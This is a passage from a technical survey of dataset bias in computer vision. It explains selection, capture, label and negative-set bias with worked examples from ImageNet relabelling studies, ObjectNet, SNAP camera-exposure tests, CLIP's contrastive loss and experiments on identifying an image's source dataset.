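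The experiment by Pouget and colleagues partly shows how much selection bias contributes to the accuracy gap between the poorest and richest homes, because it changed the training data but kept the model and the amount of training the same. With English-only data, accuracy was 29.9% for the poorest homes and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points, so the English filter accounted for about a sixth of the original gap. Selection as a whole probably accounts for more, since the worldwide data still came from the web and shared its skew.

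Wang and colleagues tested whether a larger collection would help. Their datasets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs were random samples from the full 100 billion, so all three had the same q. The error rate for naming Dollar Street objects was 50.0% with 1 billion pairs, 48.6% with 10 billion and 47.4% with 100 billion. Multiplying the data by a hundred removed only 2.6 points of error. We should expect this if most of the problem is in q rather than the sample size, although some of the remaining error comes from Dollar Street's overlapping labels.

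Some objects have no category in well-known datasets. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) searched the category lists of seven such datasets for 100 objects that appear rarely in Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots. ImageNet listed 8 and COCO, a standard dataset for object detection, listed 2. Thirty-four of the objects were in none of the seven lists. The comparison covered only category names, so a calabash could still appear in a picture under another label.

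Selection does not explain the whole gap. When Nwatu and colleagues described objects by their use, for example as something that provides a place to sleep, CLIP's performance gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 points. The pictures and the model stayed the same, so part of the gap must come from the words. Capture may also contribute, if photographs from poorer homes are darker or more cluttered. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) shows how to separate these causes. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical pictures of the same kind of object and recorded how it differed. Differences in pose suggest capture bias, while differences in style or type suggest selection bias.

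### Habits of photographers and cameras

The best-known capture bias is that photographers put the object in the middle of the picture. A program trained on such pictures can do well by using only the middle of each one, but this will not help a robot that sees a cup at the edge of its view. Torralba and Efros searched Google Images for "mug" and found another capture bias, with almost all the handles on the right. In a kitchen, the handle can point in any direction, depending on where the viewer stands. This capture bias can occur without selection bias, since the mugs may be representative.

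Camera settings are a less visible source of bias. Three of them control how bright a photograph is: the aperture (the size of the opening that admits light, written as an F-number), the shutter speed (how long the shutter stays open) and the ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the signal). *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) collected these settings from 13 popular datasets. The values clustered around a few standard ones, such as shutter speeds of 1/60 and 1/125 of a second. The camera had chosen the exposure automatically in 72% of cases, and most pictures came from well-lit places. Only 3.3% of the 1.3 billion images still had all three settings attached, so the rest might not follow the same pattern.

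Whether this clustering is a bias again depends on p. The datasets would be quite representative for a program that sorts people's holiday photographs, since those also come mostly from automatic cameras in good light. They would be badly biased for a program that must work on a dim factory floor.

### ObjectNet and SNAP

In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published ObjectNet, a test set designed to counter the effect of photographers' habits. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and told them how to turn each object, where to stand and which room to use. The set contains 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Recognition programs of the time performed 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

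ObjectNet is no longer so difficult. The largest model in *SigLIP 2* scores about 88% on it and 85% on ImageNet, though the two scores are not directly comparable because ObjectNet has fewer categories. Like other controlled tests, ObjectNet is not a representative sample of the world either. Its instructions required objects to be upside down more often than people keep them that way. It is designed to vary conditions that usually occur together, so that researchers can see which ones a program depends on.

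SNAP applies the same idea to camera settings. Kotseruba and Tsotsos put a camera on a tripod facing a table covered in grey cloth, with two LED panels as the only light. They arranged 100 scenes, ten for each of ten kinds of object, including cups, ties, laptops and phones. Each scene had two to five objects of one kind. They photographed every scene in bright and dim light with all combinations of 18 shutter speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures. After discarding pictures that were almost entirely black or white, they had 37,558 images.

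Different settings can produce nearly identical pictures. To group them, the two researchers calculated an exposure value,

EV = log₂(F² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100),

where F is the F-number and t is the exposure time in seconds. At F-number 8, an exposure of 1/125 of a second at ISO 100 gives log₂(8,000), or about 13. Halving the time to 1/250 raises the first term by 1, and doubling the ISO to 200 raises the second by 1, so EV stays the same. Within each lighting condition, one step in EV halves or doubles the exposure. The researchers numbered the steps from the camera's automatic choice, with negative numbers for darker pictures.

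They tested 23 image classifiers. Only two did as well on average as they had on ImageNet, and the accuracy of the others fell by 10 to 50%, although the scenes were simple and the objects familiar. Exposure was a large part of the reason. On pictures within two steps of the automatic setting, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet scores. They did worse on pictures that were too bright, and worse still on pictures that were too dark. Overexposure harmed the 16 object detectors more than underexposure did. Larger models with more training data did better, and one recognised over 70% of objects even in nearly black images. Because model size and training data increased together, the results cannot show which mattered.

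Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of groups of pictures that looked essentially the same. This figure may be too low, because a group counted as inconsistent only if the standard deviation of its scores was greater than their mean. If a classifier is right on a share m of the pictures in a group, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), which exceeds m only when m is below one half. So a classifier that was right on six out of ten near-identical pictures would not have counted as inconsistent.

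For comparison, 43 people viewed SNAP images for a fifth of a second each, then named or counted the objects. At the best exposure, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 77–80% for the three best of the 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. People averaged only 66% over all exposures because they could see almost nothing in the darkest images. Four of the models matched or exceeded that average.

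Most classifiers in SNAP did badly on phones and often labelled them as iPods, apparently because of selection bias. ImageNet's pictures mostly date from before 2009, so its phones tend to have keys or flip open, while its iPods look more like modern smartphones. Changing the camera settings could not have fixed this. SNAP is also a limited test of capture bias, since it used one camera, two light levels and objects in standard poses. Phone cameras, which matter more in practice, might give different results.

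### Film and cameras tuned to lighter skin

Capture bias can also affect images of people. For decades, photographic laboratories adjusted their colour printing with Kodak reference cards that showed a light-skinned woman, known as Shirley cards after an early model. Lorna Roth, a media scholar, traced their history in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009). Technicians adjusted the equipment until the woman's skin looked right, and darker faces often lost detail, especially in group photographs with lighter ones. Former Kodak employees told Roth that some of the pressure for better film came from makers of chocolate and wooden furniture, who wanted the browns of their products to look right.

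Digital cameras can produce a similar result through automatic exposure, which is usually set to produce a medium brightness over much of the frame, so a dark face against a bright wall may come out too dark. This is capture bias if we count the camera and its calibration among the conditions v. A dataset may include dark-skinned people in the right proportion, so that q(c) equals p(c), and still show them underexposed more often than other people. Adding more photographs from the same cameras would not correct this.

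It is harder to say how much this affects recognition. SNAP found that classifiers do worse on dark images, but its images contained no people. Gender Shades found that commercial face analysis had higher error rates for darker-skinned women, and the cameras could be one of the causes. Whether the photographs are biased also depends on the choice of target world. They are biased relative to what a person in the room would see, but they may not be biased relative to the photographs that a program will receive from the same cameras, even though those cameras work less well for some people than for others.

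### The 2011 remedies and their limits

Torralba and Efros recommended reducing selection bias by collecting pictures from several sources, such as search engines in different countries. They cited ImageNet as an example, but Shankar and colleagues later found that about 45% of its pictures came from the United States. Torralba and Efros thought it might be even better to start with a large collection of unlabelled pictures and pay people to label them, which avoids choosing pictures by keyword. Such a collection would still be shaped by what people decide to photograph and upload. Wang and colleagues gathered 100 billion pairs with no filter for quality or language, which is close to the largest possible collection of this kind, and their models still misnamed nearly half of the Dollar Street objects.

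To reduce capture bias, Torralba and Efros advised in 2011 sampling better and altering the pictures during training by flipping them left to right, shifting or distorting them slightly, or cropping them in different ways. Flipping deals with the mug handles, and cropping deals with centred objects. But these operations only rearrange what is already in the picture, so they cannot turn the side of a car into its front or restore detail in a face that the camera recorded as solid black. Flipping can also introduce errors. It reverses any text, as Torralba and Efros pointed out, and moves a car's steering wheel to the other side and traffic to the other side of the road. Because these errors change the content of the pictures, a remedy for capture bias can create a small selection bias.

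## Label bias and negative set bias

Label bias concerns how people label the pictures that selection and capture have brought into a dataset. It means that q(y | x) differs from p(y | x), so a picture's labels in the dataset differ from those it should have for the task.

Label bias covers three problems that need different remedies. A labeller may make a mistake, such as calling a kayak a canoe. Two labels may both be defensible, as with "grass" and "lawn". Or the category may be something like beauty, where no fact determines the correct label.

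### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's labels are the most closely studied in the field. The commonly used version has 1,000 categories, over a million training images, and 50,000 validation images that researchers use as a test set. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms. They searched the web for pictures of each category and paid online workers to select the ones that contained an object of that kind.

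Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that this was a leading question. The workers didn't know what the other categories were, so they could easily accept the name of one terrier breed for a picture of another, and ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds. In effect, the search engine chose the label and the workers could only accept or reject it. Tsipras and colleagues asked workers the same kind of question about several possible labels for each of 10,000 validation images. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's own. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the candidates side by side and had to choose.

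### Counting the mistakes

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model to flag 5,440 ImageNet validation images with doubtful labels, then showed each image to five workers. The workers could choose ImageNet's label, the model's label, both or neither. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three of the five workers chose ImageNet's label alone.

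| Majority answer | Images |
|---|---|
| The model's label | 1,428 |
| Both labels | 597 |
| Neither label | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

Only the 1,721 images in the "model's label" and "neither" rows, 3.4% of the set, look like clear labeling errors. For the other flagged images, either both labels were valid or the workers disagreed. The true number of errors is probably higher, because nobody checked the images that the model did not flag.

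Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set from scratch. Seven trained annotators, with suggestions from models, drew boxes around the objects that stood out in each picture. By the paper's count, about 12% of the original labels were wrong: 2,763 images showed a single category other than the labelled one, 1,387 showed several categories but not the labelled one, and 1,886 showed none of the 1,000 categories.

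Even this count is uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared it with a relabelling from 2020. The share of wrong labels was 11.1% by the new labels, excluding unclear cases, and 15.7% by the older ones. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images, so the disagreements outnumber the errors found with the new labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) had found the same problem in earlier corrections. Of the validation images, 57.2% had been reviewed by more than one study, but the images on which all the reviewers agreed made up only 33% of the validation set. The studies had interpreted the categories differently.

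### Hard tests collect wrong labels

Labeling mistakes do the most damage in tests made from difficult pictures. When programs become too good for a test, researchers often build a harder one from pictures that current programs get wrong. But a correct answer is also marked wrong if the label is wrong, so this method collects mislabeled pictures along with hard ones.

Guo measured the effect by running 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation set. All 66 failed on 1,892 images, 3.8% of the total, and 61% of these had a wrong label. The quantities are related by

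θ = πc / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels at the start, f the share of all images that survive the screening, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and θ the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Here c is 61% × 3.8 / 11.1, or about 21%. The same arithmetic gives under 2% for correctly labelled images, so a wrong label made an image roughly 12 times as likely to survive.

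Only 11% of the pictures that survived the screening showed a single, correctly labelled kind of object that no classifier could name, which is what a hard test needs. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test built this way, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Screening does not always leave so many wrong labels. For ImageNet-A, another screened test, people also selected clear pictures of single objects, and about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet.

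### When more than one label is right

ImageNet has separate categories for "laptop" and "notebook computer", although most people now use the words interchangeably. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training pictures. It classified 44.6% of the "laptop" pictures as notebooks and 17.2% of the "notebook" pictures as laptops, but nothing about the computers makes these answers wrong. Other categories overlap because one is broader. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the example of "tusker", an animal with tusks, which includes African elephants and many Indian ones.

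The same category can contain both mistaken and defensible labels. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat. ImageNet's pictures for this category include striped domestic cats, which also fit the category "tabby", and small wild cats from Central and South America, which people also call tiger cats. The pictures also include tigers, which are labeling mistakes.

Many pictures also show several things but have only one label. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one category in 33.3% of validation images. Earlier relabellings found fewer, between 11.0% and 21.6%, partly because they did not ask annotators to look as thoroughly. Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 such pictures among their 10,000, and in 650 of them most workers thought the main object was not the labelled one. For example, the label might be "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, when the military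 uniform below it was more prominent.

Whether this kind of disagreement causes label bias depends on how the dataset records it. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of picture "grass" and 40% would call it "lawn", and the task is to predict what people say. Then p(y | x) is split 60 to 40. If the makers ask one random person about each picture, the labels will have the same split in the long run and there will be no bias. If they take a majority vote, which is a common protection against mistakes, almost every picture will be labelled "grass" and the labels will be biased.

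Some datasets therefore keep the disagreement among annotators. CIFAR-10H, which Guo also used, records about 50 people's votes for each picture in a standard test set. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives each bounding box a probability for every category instead of a single label.

Models can learn the habits behind one-sided labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), the source of the older relabelling that Guo used, describes an imagined "oracle" that knows all the valid labels for a picture and chooses one at random. The oracle would match ImageNet's label on 29.9% of the "desktop computer" pictures, most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two leading classifiers matched ImageNet's label on 71.1%.

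That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a program that answered "desktop computer" for every such scene would get all these pictures right and the ones labeled "monitor" wrong. But the best models beat the oracle across the 253 ambiguous categories, which would be hard to do without learning which of several objects ImageNet's labels tend to name.

Results with the new labels support this explanation. The measured accuracy of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91.4%. On pictures that showed only one category and that ImageNet had mislabeled, GPT-5.4 was right 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%, although EVA-02 was much more accurate overall.

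### What it takes to measure gender or beauty

Someone can in principle check whether a boat is a kayak or a canoe, but there is no object against which to check a label such as "attractive". Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, analyse such cases using social science's distinction between a construct, the abstract thing that someone wants to measure, and its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into data. A reader who treats the two as the same will miss any mismatch between them.

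Height is their simplest example. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error. The mean of many measurements approaches h unless they are statistically biased, and the bias may differ between groups. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more.

Dataset makers rely on the same idea when they combine several people's labels. We can write each label as h + b + εₙ, where h is the true value, b is an error that all the labellers share, and εₙ is the individual error of labeller n. Averaging over more labellers reduces the individual errors but leaves b unchanged. For beauty, the formula assumes too much, because it requires a true value h. Fabbrizzi and colleagues cite a dataset of faces scored for beauty as an example of a poorly defined category. Its average scores may be a good measure of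 what those labellers liked, but adding labellers would not make them a measure of beauty itself.

Jacobs and Wallach require a measurement to be reliable and valid. It is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result while the construct stays the same. It is valid to the degree that it measures what it is supposed to measure. They divide validity into seven aspects, which the table below applies to a dataset in which strangers label each face "male" or "female".

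| Aspect of validity | Question about the gender labels |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible? |
| Content | Do they capture everything that "gender" is supposed to mean here, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do they agree with a sound measure, such as people's own answers? |
| Discriminant | Do they partly track something else, such as hair length? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that the labellers did not use? |
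| Hypothesis | Do they support well-founded claims about gender? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when someone uses the labels, including any whom the labels insult? |

These labels could easily be reliable and look plausible but fail other tests. Using only the categories "male" and "female" leaves out people who are neither. If the labellers judge gender by hair length, they will mislabel short-haired women more often than other people, but will still agree with one another because they all judge the same way.

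Unlike with beauty, the person in a picture can usually say what their gender is, but the picture may not show it. Two people who look alike can have different genders, in which case p(y | x) is split and labellers can only guess. Jacobs and Wallach therefore prefer people's own reports. They think inferring gender or race from other features is likely to cause harm even when researchers do it carefully.

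The labels might still validly measure how strangers perceive people, if the dataset's makers say that is what the labels record. Jacobs and Wallach call race and gender "essentially contested" constructs, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting views of what race and gender are. Dataset makers have to choose one of these views and say which. That choice depends partly on values, so collecting more labels cannot settle it.

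### Negative set bias and the boat example

Labels also determine which pictures a classifier learns to reject. A dataset has negative set bias for a category k when its examples of "not k" are not typical of the rest of the world, so that q(x | not k) differs from p(x | not k). Torralba and Efros thought researchers paid this bias the least attention of the four.

They illustrated the problem with boats. Almost all pictures of boats also show water, both in datasets and in the world, so the positive examples may be representative. Whether a classifier learns to recognise boats or just water depends on the negative examples.

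Suppose the training set has 500 pictures of boats and 2,000 without, and only 10 of the 2,000 show water. A classifier that labels every picture with water "boat" will get 10 of the 2,500 pictures wrong. Learning to recognise hulls and masts is much harder and would improve its accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. A test on 50 boats and 1,000 negatives from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the classifier would label all 50 boats correctly and mislabel only about five pictures of empty water, for a precision of 91%.

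But suppose that 10% of boatless pictures in the target world show water. With 1,000 negatives from that world, the same classifier would raise 100 false alarms, and its precision would drop to 33%. If the training negatives had included the same 10%, relying on water would have caused 200 errors in training. Learning what a boat looks like would then have reduced the training errors by much more.

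A representative negative set can still contain too few useful examples. If empty lakes are rare in the target world, a fair sample will include hardly any. Dataset makers may then want to add more, deliberately making q(x | not k) differ from p(x | not k). Mark Everingham, an organiser of the PASCAL VOC competition, suggested finding such "hard negatives" by running standard programs on a huge unlabelled collection and keeping their false alarms, after people had removed any pictures that did contain the object. Guo's results suggest that this check is essential, because selecting pictures that programs get wrong also collects wrongly labelled ones. Torralba and Efros also warned that the resulting dataset would be biased against the programs used to build it.

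### Pooling the negatives of six datasets

To test whether negative sets differ, Torralba and Efros approximated "the rest of the world" by pooling the negatives from the six datasets in their cross-dataset tests. They trained a detector on each dataset's positives and negatives, then tested it twice on positives from that dataset, once with 20,000 negatives from the same dataset and once with 20,000 from the pool. Because the number of negatives was the same, ranking the images at random would score the same in both tests. The table gives AP as a percentage.

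| Dataset | "Car", own negatives | "Car", pooled negatives | "Person", own negatives | "Person", pooled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

The SUN09 car detector lost about a fifth of its score, and the LabelMe and PASCAL detectors lost nearly as much. The detectors and the source of the positives were the same in both versions, so the negatives must have caused the drop. Torralba and Efros concluded that the detectors were classifying some of the new negatives as cars or people.

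They attributed ImageNet's good result to the variety of its negatives, and thought Caltech-101 and MSRC were too easy. Variety might explain why ImageNet's score did not fall, but the score rose, so the pool must also have been easier for that detector than ImageNet's own negatives. The result therefore does not show that ImageNet's negatives resemble the world. The pool was also only a rough substitute for the world, since it came entirely from the same six datasets.

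Missing labels may also have contributed. If labellers overlook a car, it is treated as a negative, and detecting it counts as a false alarm. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* found that re-annotating PASCAL VOC increased the number of labelled objects in both the training and validation parts. In a test with 10 positives, 10 overlooked cars among the 20,000 negatives would reduce a perfect detector's AP to about 57% on average. This could distort the 2011 comparison only if the pool had more overlooked objects than a dataset's own negatives.

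### The effect with neural features

Tommasi and colleagues looked for the same bias using features from a neural network. They trained cow classifiers on 30 positives and 1,000 negatives from one dataset and tested them on 18 positives and 1,000 negatives from another. A classifier trained on MSRCORID had an average precision of 14.1 on PASCAL. When they kept PASCAL's cows but replaced its negatives with ones from MSRCORID, the score rose to 69.4. With older, hand-designed features, the same replacement barely changed the score, from 8.6 to 8.9. They concluded that negative set bias persists regardless of the features used.

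The jump from 14.1 to 69.4 probably overstates the effect. The classifier had learned to give low scores to pictures like MSRCORID's negatives, so a PASCAL picture without a cow might also rank above them just because it looked different. Ranking PASCAL pictures without cows against the same negatives would have shown how much this mattered. The effect was much smaller for a classifier trained on the laboratory pictures in ETH80. Changing the negatives raised its PASCAL score only from 7.2 to 11.2, so its main problem was probably that it did not recognise real cows.

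### Whether negative set bias is a separate category

To illustrate their view that negative set bias mixes selection and label bias, Fabbrizzi and colleagues give the example of a dataset that divides people into "white" and "non-white", in which the "non-white" pictures do not represent everyone the term covers. The notation of the earlier sections can test their view. By the rules of probability,

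q(x | not k) = q(x) · q(not k | x) / q(not k).

On the right, q(x) is the frequency of each image, which depends on the choice of scenes and how people photograph them. The term q(not k | x) depends on the labels, and q(not k), the overall share of negatives, follows from the other two. If the images and labels both match the target world, the negatives must match it too, so Fabbrizzi and colleagues are right that negative set bias does not occur independently.

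Capture bias can also cause negative set bias, though their account leaves it out. Suppose a dataset has the right mixture of scenes without cars but shows them all in bright sunshine. Its negatives will be unrepresentative even though the selection and the labels are correct.

Selection bias can also occur without negative set bias. If half the pictures in a dataset show cars, compared with 1% in the target world, the dataset has selection bias. But the pictures without cars could still be a perfect sample of the target world's scenes without cars.

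Negative set bias is worth keeping as a separate term. Dataset makers often collect positives and negatives separately, so a dataset can naturally be described by the share of positives, the distribution of positive images q(x | k), and the distribution of negative images q(x | not k), which makes the negative set a separate component. The bias also depends on the category, since the same pictures may be good negatives for "car" and poor ones for "boat". Tommasi and colleagues attribute it to each dataset having its own list of categories and therefore its own selection of negatives. The remedy for poor "boat" negatives is to collect more pictures without boats, which is easy to overlook when examining only the pictures with boats.

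*Salient Object Detection* suggests that negative set bias may affect labels through annotators' preferences for certain kinds of object, which makes it hard to separate from label bias.

### Negatives in image-text training

Models such as CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with captions, with no collection of pictures marked "not a boat". Other pictures' captions take the place of negatives. In CLIP's training, a program takes a batch of N pairs and calculates a similarity score sᵢⱼ between each image i and each caption j. The loss for image i is

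−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / the sum of exp(sᵢⱼ) over all captions j in the batch ).

This is small only if the image matches its own caption much better than the other N − 1 captions. A similar term compares each caption with all the images. SigLIP treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question, with N correct matches and N² − N incorrect ones.

The negative set is therefore the rest of the batch, usually a random sample of the same collection. If a picture has the caption "a fishing boat in the harbour", most of the other captions will be about things such as shoes, weddings and kitchens, so the model can find the right one just by recognising water. To rule out a caption such as "the empty harbour", it would also have to recognise the boat. If one caption in 100,000 is like that, a batch of 30,000 has only about a 26% chance of containing at least one.

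Selection bias in the collection directly biases these negatives. If a filter removes most captions about Iran, the model will rarely have to distinguish the Milad Tower from the CN Tower, which may partly explain the confusion Pouget and colleagues found. The method also creates label errors. If a batch contains two pictures of dogs on beaches, each caption may fit both, but it counts as wrong for one of them under the loss.

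To use a trained CLIP model as a classifier, a user supplies a list of category names, and the model picks the one that best matches the picture. The other names on the list serve as the negative set. If the choices are "boat" and "car", recognising water may be enough to identify a picture of a boat, but if the list also includes "lake", the model has to recognise the boat itself.

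## Measuring dataset bias since 2011, and what comparison cannot see

Each of the four biases is a difference between a dataset and its target world. Researchers rarely have a record of that world, so since 2011 they have mostly measured how datasets differ from one another.

### Separating what datasets share from what they do not

In 2012 Khosla and colleagues tried to remove these differences during training. They wrote the feature weights of a linear classifier for dataset i as a sum,

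wᵢ = w + Δᵢ.

Here w holds the "visual world" weights, which all the datasets share, and Δᵢ is a bias vector for dataset i alone. Training looks for the values that minimise

½‖w‖² + (λ/2) Σ‖Δᵢ‖² + C₁·E(w) + C₂·ΣE(wᵢ),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and Σ is a sum over the datasets. E(w) is the error of the shared weights on the training pictures from every dataset, and E(wᵢ) is the error of the combined weights on the pictures from dataset i. The constants C₁ and C₂ set how much each kind of error counts. If λ is very large, the bias vectors shrink to almost nothing and one classifier serves all the datasets. If λ is zero, nothing holds the bias vectors down and each dataset can have its own weights. The term E(w) forces the shared weights to recognise cars without help from any bias vector, so a user can apply them alone to a new dataset.

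The gain was modest. On cars from the four training datasets, the shared weights had an average AP of 70.9, compared with 69.9 for an ordinary classifier trained on the pooled pictures. When Khosla and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, the shared weights beat the ordinary classifier by 2.8% over five categories.

They also tested whether each bias vector had captured anything specific to its dataset, by using the vectors alone to pick out that dataset's pictures of cars and people. Random ordering would score 25. The dataset's own vector did best in seven of the eight cases, scoring from 37.3 for LabelMe's cars to 95.4 for Caltech-101's people. But when Tommasi and colleagues reran the method with features from a neural network, they concluded that it did not help.

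Tommasi and colleagues also proposed the measure CD, described earlier, to replace percentage drop. Their cow classifier trained on ETH80, using the older features, scored 29.8 on ETH80 and 2.3, 2.3 and 2.0 on other datasets, a drop of 92.6%. The difference between the ETH80 score and the mean of the others is 27.6, so CD is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.276)), or 0.57. The classifier trained on MSRCORID had a smaller percentage drop, 82.0%, but a higher CD, 0.61, because its score on its own dataset was much higher. The two measures therefore give opposite rankings of the datasets' bias.

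CD is also hard to interpret. Tommasi and colleagues described bias as more significant the closer CD comes to 1, but the difference between the scores is at most 100, so CD cannot rise above 0.73. Since CD depends only on that difference, reporting the difference itself would be simpler.

### The naming game with neural networks

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the 2011 naming game with three much larger datasets. YFCC has 100 million photographs from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from the internet, and DataComp has a billion captioned images from Common Crawl. Researchers use all three to train general-purpose models, so one might expect them to cover a similar range of things.

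A neural network with 27 million parameters, trained on a million images from each dataset, correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images. Random guessing would get 33.3%. A network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty people with a background in machine learning tried the same task on 100 images each. They could study labelled examples for as long as they liked, but they averaged 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%.

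Liu and He added three more datasets and tested all 20 possible groups of three. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and was below 80% only in the four groups that contain both DataComp and LAION, two collections filtered from Common Crawl. Datasets with the same source are harder to tell apart, whether or not they represent the world accurately.

To test whether the network was just memorising pictures, Liu and He drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC, so that no real pattern distinguished them. With 1,000 images in each, the network learned the training labels perfectly. With 100,000 it could not learn them at all, and its accuracy on new images was always about 33%. On the real datasets, accuracy on new images was 43.2% when the network trained on 10,000 images from each without random alterations. It rose to 84.7% with a million images and heavy alterations, which make memorising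 much harder. The network must therefore have found patterns that run through each dataset.

This does not show what the patterns are. They might be differences in what the pictures depict, or just traces of how websites and dataset makers stored the files. Liu and He tried to disrupt such traces by changing the colours, adding noise, blurring the pictures or shrinking them. Accuracy was still 78.4% at 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4% at 32 by 32, and they concluded that low-level traces were not mainly responsible for the accuracy.

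### Which differences are enough to identify a dataset

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated the patterns by removing most of the information from each picture and training a new classifier on what was left. They used YFCC, CC and DataComp again but with shorter training, and reached 82.0% accuracy on the original pictures.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
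|---|---|
| The original picture | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2 |
| A reconstruction from a compressed code | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| The estimated depth of each pixel | 73.1 |
| Broad light and dark areas only (low frequencies) | 70.4 |
| A map of the kind of object at each pixel | 69.8 |
| A paragraph describing the picture | 66.1 |
| A sentence describing the picture | 63.8 |
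| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9 |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| The average colour | 48.5 |

These figures show which kinds of information are enough to identify a dataset, but not which ones a network uses when it is given the full image. We also cannot add the figures up, because the kinds of information overlap. For example, an outline of a street and a caption about a street both suggest an outdoor photograph.

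The most informative result comes from the captions. A model wrote them from the images, and the classifier, which saw only the text, identified the source dataset about twice as often as chance. Zeng and colleagues also used language models to summarise how the captions differed. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people doing things together, DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds, and CC has some of both.

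They suggested that these differences arose because Flickr users upload personal photographs and landscapes, while DataComp's makers selected pictures that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show one object. DataComp's surplus of products is selection bias if the dataset is meant to represent what people see around them, but it might be an advantage for a program that searches shop catalogues.

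### Traces of image size

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Amir Hossein Saleknia and Mohammad Sabokrou argued in 2026 that the naming game mostly detects how pictures were resized. The original pictures in each dataset have a characteristic range of sizes. Networks need inputs of one size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers shrink large pictures and enlarge small ones. Both operations leave slight traces, which a network can use to work out the original size and hence the likely dataset.

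Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on YFCC, CC and DataComp, with accuracies of 84% to 87%, and ran three experiments.

They first gave the networks computer-generated textures that contained no objects. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. An even split would have assigned about 333 to each dataset. This is good evidence that the networks respond to size, but the textures gave them little else to respond to.

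In another test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, to make the traces of size more alike. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. Shrinking the pictures also destroyed real detail, so the change in those traces may not account for the whole drop.

Finally, they shrank each picture, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, which left only what the resizing had changed. Networks trained on these "residual" images reached 88% to 89% accuracy, better than on the pictures themselves. Saleknia and Sabokrou took this to mean that resizing traces are enough to identify a picture's dataset. But a residual image also contains the outlines of objects, because resizing changes a picture most at its edges, and Zeng and colleagues got 73.2% from outlines alone.

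### Grouping pictures by content

Saleknia and Sabokrou also proposed a test meant to ignore such traces. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures with similar content usually have similar lists. They reduced each list to 20 numbers and sorted the pictures into three groups with k-means, without using any information about which dataset each picture came from. They then matched the groups to the datasets in whichever way gave the best score.

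The procedure scored 47.0% on the three datasets, where chance would give 33.3%. It grouped images from a standard set of ten kinds of object with 81.8% accuracy, so it can find differences in content when they are large. Saleknia and Sabokrou called the result for the three datasets near-random and concluded that earlier studies had greatly overstated the differences in content.

DINOv2 was a good choice because it was trained without labels or captions. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 vision models and found that those trained this way generally kept the fewest traces of compression and resizing. As a control, Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp pictures with software that fills in plausible detail. A classifier trained on the DINOv2 features could tell the enlarged pictures from the originals 76.6% of the time.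 Grouping by k-means scored 50.0%, which is chance and the expected result when the content is the same.

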